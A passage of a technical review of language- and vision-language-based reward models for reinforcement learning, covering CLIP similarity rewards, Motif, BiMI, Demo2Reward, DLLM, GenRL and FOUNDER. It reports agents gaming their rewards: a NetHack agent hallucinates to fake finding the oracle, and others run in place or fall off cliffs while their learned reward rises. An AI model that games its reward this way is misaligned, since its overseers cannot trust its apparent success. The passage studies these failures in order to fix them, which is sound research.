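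This was enough to balance a double pendulum upside down. The agent did slightly better than with the programmed reward, which its designers had tuned for agents that receive exact positions instead of images. But the same method failed at pushing, stacking and placing objects with a simulated robot arm, because CLIP recognised the objects but not how they were arranged. When the goal was a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached and then dropped for the image where they were closest.

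Mahmoudieh and colleagues then used CLIP only to locate each object. Simple rules turned the coordinates into captions, so that an object with a smaller horizontal coordinate was "on the left of" the other. They trained a second model on these captions and gave a reward of 1 whenever the goal sentence fitted the image better than a set of wrong sentences did. Agents trained with this reward performed as well as agents trained with the programmed reward on all three tasks. However, the method still required some of the manual work of programming a reward, because someone had to write rules for nine spatial relations and supply the objects' names in advance.

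Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, went back to plain similarity with a much larger version of CLIP and no further training. They also proposed an optional correction. Besides the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a person writes a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". With $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for the image, goal and baseline vectors, each scaled to length 1, the reward is

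$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

where $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on it nearest to $\mathbf{s}$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts, so a change in the background has no effect unless it also shifts the image vector from "robot" towards "robot kneeling". The two sentences may not capture everything relevant, and intermediate values of $\alpha$ usually worked best.

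The main experiment used plain similarity to teach poses to a simulated humanoid. One of the researchers judged the episodes, counting a pose as a success if the humanoid held it for at least half of the episode. Five of the eight poses had a 100% success rate: kneeling, standing up, raising the arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. Hands on hips reached 64%, while crossed arms and standing on one leg had 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible. The environment has a programmed reward only for standing up, so the experiment couldn't compare the two kinds of reward on the other poses.

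These goals suit a similarity reward unusually well. A person who asks for a kneeling robot wants it to keep kneeling, so it makes sense to reward the robot at every step. There is no need to detect a moment of success, as there is with "go to the red key".

The method was also sensitive to the simulator's appearance and to model size. With the original colours, the agent knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Agreement with human labels improved steadily with size across four CLIP models, but only the largest could train the agent to kneel, so a reward model can improve considerably before an agent learns anything useful from it.

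### A language model's preferences in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had a language model compare events instead of measuring their similarity to a goal. They used NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, read pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The researchers then trained a small reward network $r$ to reproduce the choices, using

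$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

for the probability that Llama prefers observation $o_1$ to $o_2$. A reward of 2 against a reward of 1, for example, corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the first. The network reads only the message, so Motif is a method for captions and not for images.

Before giving the reward to the agent, the program sets low values to zero and divides the rest by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has already appeared in the episode. Opening the same door repeatedly therefore brings less and less reward.

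An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon to collect points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif-trained agent killed more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards combined got the highest score.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute part of this success to *anticipatory* rewards. A novelty bonus would reward the agent when it finds a new room, and the agent would then have to work out that opening the door had led there. Motif rewards opening the door itself, because Llama has already learned that doors tend to lead somewhere. The reward comes sooner after the action responsible for it, which makes credit assignment easier. An anticipatory reward resembles the value of a state, but Motif adds it directly instead of rewarding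 the change in a potential, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

The comparison with the score doesn't fully separate language from numerical rewards, because the usual prompt mentioned gaining points, killing monsters, collecting gold and descending, and the messages given to Llama came from agents trained on the score. A prompt without these hints also performed well, though not as well.

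In the hardest task, the agent trained on the combined rewards learned to meet the success condition without finding the real oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The extrinsic reward is 50 for finding the oracle, and no earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time while almost never leaving the first level. It waited for a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle. The simulator counted this as success because it checked only the character's appearance.

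Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases where two rewards that work acceptably alone produce unwanted behaviour together. The false positive came from the programmed reward. An agent trained on that reward alone never discovered the trick, while the one that also had Motif's reward had learned to survive the thousands of turns the trick required. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. When the researchers changed the check so that hallucinated oracles didn't count, Motif still performed well, but with a lower success rate.

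### Why false positives do more damage

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, investigated why similarity rewards that work on short tasks often fail on long ones. They added language rewards to sparse extrinsic rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a Minigrid task where the agent must visit at least three objects in order. Each environment had a list of instructions for the agent to follow in turn. One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the instruction with the latest frame, while the other, ELLM-, compared it with changes over several frames. Both used versions of CLIP fine-tuned on expert play.

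The table gives the results for Pixl2R. The score combines the success rates on all instructions. DEIR is an exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations and uses no language.

| Added to the extrinsic reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R, paid once above a threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
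| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The ordinary Pixl2R reward made the agent worse in all three environments. So did ELLM-, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was negligible.

Huang and colleagues trace this to two faults in cosine similarity. *State entanglement* means that sentences that share many words get similar vectors even when they describe different results, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". *Composition insensitivity* means that missing or reordered steps barely change the score, so an agent that should pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get most of the reward for only picking up the tool.

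To test for these faults, the researchers played videos backwards, inserted "do not" into instructions, swapped the order of two tasks and cut out one of them. The scores stayed high, even though training had included similar altered pairs as negative examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Accuracy on recorded examples did little to predict such errors. In Crafter, about 98% of the judges' positive classifications on test data were correct, but an agent in training reaches many situations that don't appear in recordings of experts.

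The rule for giving rewards made the problem worse. The original methods give the agent the similarity score as a reward at every step until the total for an instruction reaches 2, then move on to the next instruction. If a score of 0.5 is high enough to be rewarded, four steps at that score are enough. An agent could therefore get through the whole list without carrying out any of the instructions.

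For the theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the language reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of the state's value under the best policy, $V^*(s)$. Errors in the estimate can leave the trained policy worse than the best one. An earlier result limits that loss to at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

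Here $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, with higher values giving the estimate less weight, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value once the extra reward is included. The first sum covers states that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits, and it grows when the estimate is too low. The second covers states that the agent's own policy $\pi$ visits, and it grows when the estimate is too high. If the estimate is suitably cautious everywhere, the second sum is never positive. But an estimate that is too high somewhere, unlike one that is too low, attracts the agent there, so the agent encounters the error more often and the second sum can keep growing.

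This makes the difference plausible but doesn't prove it, because the formula only gives an upper limit and false negatives increase its first sum. Discounting is a simpler explanation. In Crafter and Minigrid, the discount factor was 0.95, so a reward of 1 that is at least 45 steps away is worth less than 0.1 now. An agent choosing between that goal and a nearby false reward of 0.1 will prefer the false reward.

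The best evidence comes from simulated judges that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with only the extrinsic reward never reached the exit, while one that also had a perfect judge always did. The other four kinds of agent also received an exploration bonus called RND. With the bonus and no judge, all runs reached the exit, and adding a perfect judge made learning faster. When the judge also gave small rewards for coming near each target, only 73.3% of runs succeeded. When it ignored the order of the instructions, 16.7% succeeded, because agents kept heading for the exit door without first fetching the key. Having the bonus and no judge is equivalent to having a judge that misses every success, and that agent still did better than the agents with false positives.

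A second comparison is less convincing. Huang and colleagues removed a percentage of the correct rewards in one condition and added false rewards to the same percentage of the map in the other. The false rewards did more damage, but a map has far more locations than goals, so there were probably many more false rewards than removed ones. The result therefore doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

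AGILE's agents did well despite many early false positives, probably because AGILE kept retraining its reward model with the agent's recent states as negative examples. A state that the agent exploited would therefore tend to lose its reward. Huang and colleagues didn't update their reward models during training, so an agent could exploit the same error indefinitely.

### What the binary mutual-information reward changes

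Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, first replaces the repeated payments with a single reward for each instruction. The judge has to give a score above a threshold $\hat q$, which they set so that about 90% of known successes pass. BiMI then subtracts the frequency $p(l_k)$ with which instruction $l_k$ passed the threshold during the previous round of training:

$$r(\tau,l_k) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l_k\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\} - p(l_k),\ 0\big)$$

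The term $p(l_k\mid\tau)$ is the judge's score for the recent behaviour $\tau$. If the judge accepted "climb the ladder" at 2% of all steps, the reward for the next success is 0.98. If the rate was 60%, which suggests that the judge is rewarding almost anything, the reward is only 0.4. The subtraction is a simplified form of *mutual information*, a measure of how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which instruction it carried out.

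BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge. Most of the gain in Minigrid came from giving the reward only once, above a threshold. This is close to a first-arrival reward, but Huang and colleagues changed the threshold and the number of rewards together, so we can't tell how much the timing contributed. The threshold limits how many real successes the reward model rejects on examples like those used to set it, but not how many failures the model accepts.

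In Crafter, subtracting the frequency lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95. The agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI penalises it for doing so. None of the language rewards in Crafter reached the 16.8 that the agent scored without them. Combining BiMI with the exploration method DEIR clearly beat DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, but the combination was only slightly ahead in Minigrid and far behind in Crafter.

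### Rewriting the goal sentence

Models that answer questions about images have since increasingly replaced similarity scores. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a vision-language model compares pairs of images, much as Llama compared messages for Motif. It also describes systems, such as RoboReward, that rate a robot's progress. The simplest systems show the model a video and ask whether the task is complete.

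More capable models still produce false positives. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to judge success. The model often judged the task complete while the robot was still picking up the nut. During training the robot collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the instruction. It needs between 3 and 10 demonstrations, in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration off after every step, so a 100-step demonstration yields 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second vision-language model sees examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new wording $p$. The program keeps it if it improves

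$$\hat O(p) = \mathrm{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The low weight on TPR reflects the view that false positives are much worse than missed successes. It also means that a wording that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid getting stuck there, the researchers repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

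For a task of moving a can, the new wording reduced the judge's false positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes it detected fell from 100% to 68.8%. Both figures come from the three demonstrations used in the search, so the judge could do worse in new situations. On four simulated table-top tasks from MetaWorld, Demo2Reward still raised success by up to 40% over the original instructions, and it came close to the programmed reward when the robot had to push a coffee mug. Agents trained with the programmed reward reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80% on these tasks. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched the true reward over three training runs.

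The judge computed a reward only once per episode, at the end, to save computation. The agents also learned from demonstrations, so they didn't have to discover the whole task from this end-of-horizon reward.

Some of the new instructions are inaccurate. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper affects how the stick looks to the model. A sentence that works well with the judge may no longer describe the goal as a person would.

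### Image scores as a shaping reward

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) use an image-based score only to guide the agent, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Their model computes the score from two camera images and a goal sentence. Frozen encoders convert these inputs into vectors, and a small trained network converts the vectors into the score. The training data came mainly from 24 tasks in Meta-World+, a revised version of MetaWorld, where programmed rewards already measure progress.

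The network learns to rank pairs of moments instead of reproducing the exact rewards. If $\Delta s$ is the difference between its two scores and $y$ is 1 when the first moment has the higher true reward and −1 otherwise, the loss is

$$\ell(\Delta s) = \log\big(1 + e^{-y\,\Delta s/\tau}\big)$$

with $\tau$ controlling how sharply the loss responds to mistakes. Motif learns from preferences in almost the same way, but its preferences come from a language model.

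Krack and colleagues used the score as a potential and added the resulting shaping reward to a programmed reward for success. They trained policies from scratch on eight of the tasks and compared them with policies trained on the full programmed reward or on the success reward alone. The success reward alone was enough for a few tasks, such as closing a window. Most required either the programmed progress reward or the predicted one, and no policy solved the assembly task within a million steps.

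They caution that the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't strictly apply, because an image may hide part of the state. This seems too cautious for their simulator. If the camera setup stays the same, each state produces one pair of images and therefore one score, which is enough for the guarantee to hold, provided the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. Details hidden from the cameras can still make the score less helpful.

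All eight tasks were in the reward model's training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a new sentence can teach a new task. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on opening a drawer but held back the task of closing one. The model ranked only 51% of pairs correctly on closing, compared with 93% on familiar tasks. Part of the drop came from the programmed reward for closing the drawer, which stays nearly flat until the robot succeeds, giving little basis for ranking earlier moments. The model's ranking agreed much better with the programmed reward on expert attempts, though still less well than on familiar tasks.

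## Simulator studies of rewards computed in a world model's latent space

Dreamer could decode every latent state in an imagined rollout into an image for an image-based judge to score, but this would take time and add errors. Somniloquy translates the latent states into sentences instead. DLLM, GenRL and FOUNDER turn the goal into a vector and compare it with the world model's predictions, so they need neither images nor sentences while the policy is learning.

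A sentence embedding and a Dreamer latent state come from different networks, so the angle between them has no meaning until a method connects the two spaces. Methods differ in how they do this, which also affects when the agent gets its reward.

### DLLM: predicting a caption for every step

DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models), the method in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024), trains the world model to predict language. At each real step, a captioner describes what changed, for example "attack the zombie", and a sentence encoder turns the caption into a vector. The world model receives this vector along with the image and learns to predict both. In a 15-step imagined rollout, it predicts a caption vector for every step without generating any words.

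GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generates the goals. Every 10 or 20 steps, a program sends the language model a description of what the agent can see, what it is carrying and, in the survival games, its health. The language model returns up to five short subgoals. The same sentence encoder embeds these subgoals, so they can be compared directly with predicted captions.

A subgoal earns a reward at the first step where its cosine similarity to the predicted caption exceeds 0.5. With $w_t^k$ for the similarity to subgoal $k$ at step $t$, and $t'_k$ for the first step above the threshold, the reward is

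$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^k\, i_k\, \mathbf{1}\{t = t'_k\}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and is normally 1. The factor $i_k$ makes the reward shrink as a subgoal becomes familiar. A small network learns to reproduce the output that a second network, with fixed random weights, gives for the subgoal's vector. Its error is large for a new subgoal and falls as the subgoal recurs. The factor $i_k$ is this error minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation. Taken literally, the formula gives a negative reward for any subgoal whose error is below the mean, which would discourage the agent from repeating it.

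This is close to Somniloquy's first-arrival reward, but DLLM doesn't end the rollout when it gives the reward. DLLM rewards a subgoal only for its first match in each rollout, so the subgoal can earn a reward again in the next one. A false match rewards the wrong event and also prevents a reward for the right event later in the same rollout. For example, if the subgoal is "collect iron" and the agent collects coal, with a similarity of 0.6, the agent earns a reward for the coal but none for collecting iron later in that rollout.

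### Gains from adding DLLM's reward

DLLM adds its reward to the extrinsic reward, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could learn from the subgoals alone. The closest comparison is with Dynalang (Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier agent whose world model also predicts text and images. Dynalang learns from the extrinsic reward, and Liu and colleagues gave it the same language model's subgoals as inputs. The comparison is therefore a fairly good test of whether the subgoals are more useful as rewards than as inputs.

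In Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4 after a million steps, compared with 16.4 for Dynalang and 14.5 for DreamerV3. This was 21.1% higher than the 21.8 scored by the strongest alternative, Achievement Distillation, which doesn't use language. The score combines the success rates for 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones. DLLM did particularly well on difficult achievements such as collecting iron. Its total reward, which roughly counts the achievements unlocked in an episode, was no better than Achievement Distillation's (12.4 against 12.6).

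In Minecraft, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, DLLM averaged 10.0 after 100 million steps, 9.9% more than DreamerV3's 9.1.

HomeGrid is a simulated house where the agent does household tasks. The preprint reported a 27.7% gain over Dynalang on a reduced map, and its conference version (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) reported 41.8% in the original task setting.

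In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every language reward they tried lowered the score in Crafter. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the base agents were different. One likely reason for the difference is that DLLM's captioner learned from labels that a modified simulator produced for each change, whereas Huang and colleagues' judges had to determine from images whether an instruction matched. DLLM's subgoals also depend on the agent's current situation.

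The subgoals were often wrong but did surprisingly little harm. In the preprint's HomeGrid experiments, 53% of GPT-4's suggestions were correct when it had only the basic information. When it also knew the location and status of every object, 67% were correct, and agents using these suggestions did about as well as agents with perfect instructions. In Crafter, 39% of GPT-4's subgoals were impossible in the agent's current situation, compared with 21% of GPT-3.5's, yet GPT-4 produced slightly better agents. An impossible subgoal usually earns no reward, so it does little harm unless some other event resembles it closely enough to trigger the reward. GPT-4 also suggested feasible subgoals that the agent had not yet completed more than twice as often as GPT-3.5 did.

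### What happened when DLLM paid repeatedly

Liu and colleagues also changed parts of the reward in Crafter, with results that they present as charts:

- When a subgoal could pay more than once in a rollout, performance fell significantly.
- When the reward didn't fade with familiarity, agents did slightly better early in training but much worse later.
- Doubling the scale of the reward was catastrophic, while halving it caused only a slight drop.
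- When GPT-4 suggested subgoals without any information about the agent, performance fell significantly but remained above Dynalang's.

The drop when agents were rewarded repeatedly supports giving the reward only once, and this environment is much larger than BabyAI's single room. The drop also fits the explanation that agents repeat an easy action if they keep getting rewarded for it. But the experiment doesn't test the effect of a late reward, since both versions gave the reward as soon as the similarity crossed the threshold.

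These rewards aren't potential-based shaping, as the result for doubling the scale illustrates. If the subgoal rewards are large enough, an agent gets more total reward by pursuing the subgoals than by playing the game well.

### GenRL: turning a sentence into a short sequence of states

DLLM needs captions from its environment. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses InternVideo2, a pretrained model that embeds both text and eight-frame video clips. GenRL trains a Dreamer-style world model on recorded images and actions, without rewards or descriptions, and then adds two networks to link the world model to InternVideo2.

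The *connector* takes the embedding of a video clip and predicts the eight latent states that the world model would assign to the clip's frames. It can learn from the agent's own recordings, because InternVideo2 can embed any clip and the world model can encode the same frames. After training, the connector can use any video embedding to predict a sequence of latent states for the agent to imitate.

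A sentence embedding can't directly replace a video embedding, because text and video vectors occupy somewhat different regions of InternVideo2's space. The *aligner* moves a text vector to where a matching video vector would be. Mazzaglia and colleagues train it without captioned videos, by adding random noise to video vectors and training the aligner to recover the originals. The aligner then corrects a sentence embedding as if it were a noisy video vector. In an ablation, removing the aligner cut GenRL's average score from 0.76 to 0.17, where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 that of an expert.

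For a goal such as "spider running fast", the aligner and connector produce a target sequence, and the policy earns a reward at every imagined step for resembling it:

$$r_t = \cos\big(g(s_{t+1}),\, g(s^{\text{task}}_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the imagined state, $s^{\text{task}}_{t+1}$ is the target state, and $g$ is the first layer of the world model's image decoder.

The targets show the behaviour already under way, but a stick figure lying on the ground needs several steps to get up before it can run. If GenRL compared the targets with the imagined rollout from the start, it would penalise the figure for not running immediately. It therefore slides the first eight target states along the rollout to find where they match best. If the best match begins at step 6, GenRL compares every state up to and including step 6 with the first target state, step 7 with the second, and so on.

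This adjustment finds when the behaviour begins, but it isn't a first-arrival reward, because the agent receives a reward at every step. The adjustment also makes earlier rewards depend on later events. If the figure's later movements shift the best match from step 6 to step 10, the rewards at steps 7 to 9 change. The standard update doesn't account for this effect, because it credits an action only with rewards that follow it. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested different settings for the alignment but didn't examine this source of error.

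*LUMOS* (2025) also rewards a policy for matching latent trajectories inside a world model. The target trajectories come from expert demonstrations instead of a sentence, and a language instruction specifies which behaviour the policy should carry out.

### How GenRL compared with scoring in the language model's space

Mazzaglia and colleagues built a baseline called WM-CLIP that works in the opposite direction, predicting a video embedding from each latent state. It rewards the agent for the similarity between that embedding and the sentence embedding. Both methods use the same world model.

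The main test had 14 tasks, including walking, running and opening a microwave. Over ten runs per task, GenRL averaged 0.80 and WM-CLIP 0.70. The best method without a world model reached 0.41. GenRL's advantage was less consistent on tasks with little movement. For turning on a burner, it scored 0.62 and WM-CLIP 0.78. Mazzaglia and colleagues attribute this to the targets, which tend to move slightly even when the goal is static.

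The expert scores came from specialised agents, while GenRL had to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the data, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the language-derived reward was 80% as good as the extrinsic reward. To measure the effect of the reward, someone would have to train the same agent on the same recordings with the extrinsic reward.

GenRL also benefits indirectly from the extrinsic reward through its recordings. For Walker, a simulated two-legged body, 1.5 million of the 2.5 million observations came from agents that were learning to stand, walk or run. GenRL isn't given their rewards, but the recordings show successful behaviour. When Mazzaglia and colleagues asked the robot to open a kitchen cabinet that probably never opens in the recordings, it might reach for the cabinet but didn't open it. Locomotion was easier to extend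 to new tasks. Some of the recordings came from an agent that explored states its world model couldn't yet predict well, and this exploration produced a wider range of useful behaviour in the locomotion environments than in the kitchen.

### FOUNDER: predicting the number of steps to a goal state

*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces GenRL's target sequence with a single latent state. It uses GenRL's video-language model and aligner. A mapping network learns from recorded clips to predict each clip's final latent state from the clip's embedding. Its prediction must also retain enough information to reconstruct the embedding, so that the goal state reflects the whole clip and not just its last frame. FOUNDER includes Dreamer's running memory in the state, whereas GenRL's target states describe only individual images.

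The usual next step would be to reward cosine similarity to the goal state. FOUNDER instead trains a network $D$ to predict how many steps separate two states. If the states come from the same recording and are $c$ steps apart, the correct answer is $c/T$, where $T$ is the length of the recorded sequence. If they come from different recordings, the correct answer is the maximum, 1. The reward for each imagined state is then

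$$r_t = -D(z_t, z_g)$$

where $z_t$ is the imagined state and $z_g$ is the goal state.

Suppose $T$ is 50 and the agent is 10 steps from the goal. An agent that goes straight there is penalized 0.20 at the first state, 0.18 at the next, and so on down to 0, for a total of 1.10. One that stands still for the same 11 states is penalized 2.20. Arriving sooner is better, as with a first-arrival reward, but the agent gets useful information at every step. Once it arrives, it does best to stay, because leaving makes the penalty grow again. This reward suits "stand" or "keep running" better than "go to the red key", where the agent should be free to leave after arriving.

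The predicted distance also depends on the recordings. If the recorded agents usually took a roundabout route between two states, the network will tend to predict a long distance even if a shortcut exists. The rule for pairs from different recordings adds another error, because it can give two nearly identical states a training target of 1.

### Agents that looked successful

Wang and colleagues tested FOUNDER on 19 tasks, with six runs of each. They also trained a version that used cosine similarity as the reward. The table gives the overall averages and the results for selected tasks, on the same scale from random to expert. Cheetah is a simulated two-legged body that runs on both feet.

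| Task | GenRL | WM-CLIP | FOUNDER with cosine reward | FOUNDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Cheetah, flip | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen, turn on light | 0.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen, turn on burner | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All 19 tasks | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The failures show how an agent's behavior can resemble a goal without achieving it. GenRL's robot sometimes waved its arm near the light switch but didn't turn on the light. With the cosine reward, FOUNDER's running agents learned to stay in place, sometimes while making running movements. They performed well early in training, but their true return then fell while the reward they were learning from kept rising.

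A body frozen in a running pose can look almost the same as one that is running. In the recordings, an agent needs several steps to get from one to the other, so the predicted distance can separate the two states even when their cosine similarity is high. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a single goal state lacks information about movement over time and that the distance network supplies it.

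Cosine similarity worked well for static goals, and for the burner it did better than the predicted distance. Replacing GenRL's reward with a predicted distance left its overall average at 0.59. The improvement came from combining a single goal state with the predicted distance, because either change alone left the average at or below GenRL's.

About half of FOUNDER's advantage over GenRL comes from two tasks, the Cheetah flip and the kitchen light. Wang and colleagues also kept GenRL's original prompts for the baselines, so the wording of some goals differed slightly between methods. These differences could affect the comparison because the models are sensitive to phrasing. GenRL's prompt for sitting on the knees, for example, was "praying".

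In Minecraft, FOUNDER did about as well as GenRL on two of five tasks, including hunting a cow, and better on the other three, though each task had only three runs. Mazzaglia and colleagues had already found that GenRL's world model produced blurry reconstructions in Minecraft, which makes precise targets hard to specify.

### Checking the rewards against the true reward

Wang and colleagues also compared each method's reward with the extrinsic reward on seven locomotion tasks. They averaged both rewards over each trajectory, using trajectories saved while training all the methods. The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.54 for FOUNDER, 0.40 for WM-CLIP, 0.12 for GenRL and −0.02 for FOUNDER with the cosine reward.

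They then used each reward to classify the trajectories as good or bad. FOUNDER had a precision of 1.0, meaning that every trajectory it classified as good was good. Its recall was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the good ones. WM-CLIP had a higher recall, 0.69, but a precision of only 0.61. Wang and colleagues consider precision more important for training, for much the same reason Huang and colleagues gave for why false positives were more harmful than missed successes.

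Results on individual tasks show that these measures are only a rough guide to what an agent will learn. On Walker's standing task, FOUNDER's reward had a correlation of −0.11 and a recall of 0.02, yet its agents scored 1.01. On the walking task for Stickman, a body with arms and legs, GenRL's reward had a correlation of −0.46, but its agents scored 0.83.

One possible reason is that the test included trajectories from every method. GenRL's reward may have ranked another agent's strange behaviour too highly, but this would do no harm if GenRL's own agent never discovered that behaviour. Recorded data can also miss errors that an agent later learns to exploit, as with Huang and colleagues' judges. The falling returns of the agents that ran on the spot are therefore stronger evidence against the cosine reward than its low correlation.

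### Why GenRL scored 0.80 in one study and 0.60 in another

The two averages cover different tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the 14 tasks from GenRL's main test and added five, on which GenRL averaged 0.40. Without those five, GenRL's average in their study rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

The remaining difference, from 0.80 to 0.67, comes from running the method again. Wang and colleagues collected new data for Quadruped, a four-legged body, because the original recordings weren't available, but those tasks account for only about a fifth of the difference. Most of it comes from the kitchen tasks, for which they reused the original data. GenRL's score fell from 0.46 to 0 for the light and from 1.00 to 0.62 for sliding a cabinet. Each kitchen attempt either succeeds or fails, so these averages can vary a lot between runs, although chance may not explain the whole drop.

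FOUNDER averages 0.87 on the same 14 tasks, which is 0.20 above GenRL's score in the new runs but only 0.07 above GenRL's original score. FOUNDER is probably better, especially on tasks that GenRL misinterprets, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. WM-CLIP also scored lower in the new runs, at 0.63 on the shared tasks, but GenRL's score fell more, so GenRL's lead over WM-CLIP shrank from 0.10 to about 0.05.

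This kind of discrepancy isn't unusual. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, list fragmented evaluation practices among the field's persistent problems.

### Annotation, readability and timing

The methods differ in how much labelled data they need and in how easily a person can find out why an agent earned its reward.

| Method | Descriptions needed from the environment | What a person can inspect | When the agent earns the reward |
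|---|---|---|---|
| DLLM | Labels for training the captioner | The subgoals, as text | Once per subgoal in each rollout, when the similarity first crosses the threshold |
| GenRL | None | The target sequence, decoded into images | At every step, after aligning the sequences in time |
| FOUNDER | None | The goal state, which the world model could decode into an image | At every step, with a smaller penalty closer to the goal |

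DLLM's captioner needed about 1,000 to 100,000 labelled samples, depending on the environment. The labels follow fixed patterns that people designed, so each new kind of event needs new labels. GenRL and FOUNDER avoid this labelling, but they depend on what the video-language model has already learned. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that the model was biased towards human actions and was poor at distinguishing forward flips from backward ones.

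A person can look at GenRL's decoded targets before spending hours training a policy. If the target for "activate the light" shows an arm near the switch and the light still off, the person can try another wording. The images show what the agent should imitate, but they don't explain why a particular imagined state received a high similarity. Somniloquy's translations explain this more directly, provided they are accurate.

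None of these experiments repeats Barker and Leonetti's comparison between a first-arrival reward and an end-of-horizon reward. DLLM comes closest to their preferred rule. GenRL and FOUNDER largely avoid the delay by rewarding every step, but they depend on the score staying accurate throughout the rollout.

### Using the similarity to choose a plan

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds the world model inside a video-language model's own space, so there are no longer two spaces to connect. The pretrained model stays frozen, and a new network learns to predict how it would encode the video resulting from a proposed movement. The system compares each predicted encoding with the instruction and carries out the movement with the highest cosine similarity. Training the world model requires no language labels, but the system only chooses between movements and doesn't train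 a policy.

The main test had 288 simulated tabletop tasks with unfamiliar pictures and instructions. The robot had to identify which cube to pick up and where to put it, but it could use 12 movements already in the training data. The system completed 87% of the tasks. Ten models that map images and instructions directly to actions averaged 22% after training on the same demonstrations. They failed mostly because they chose the wrong cube or destination. On a physical arm, a version trained on more varied robot data completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks.

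Li and colleagues also replaced the predicted futures with recordings of what would really happen. Success rose only to 93%, so the world model's prediction errors reduced it relatively little. The choice of embedding model mattered far more. Even with the real futures, success was only 33% with a smaller version of the same embedding model and 0% with a CLIP-style video encoder. A better world model couldn't have fixed those failures, because the wrong future got the highest similarity score even when all the futures were accurate.

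## Training physical robots with language-based rewards

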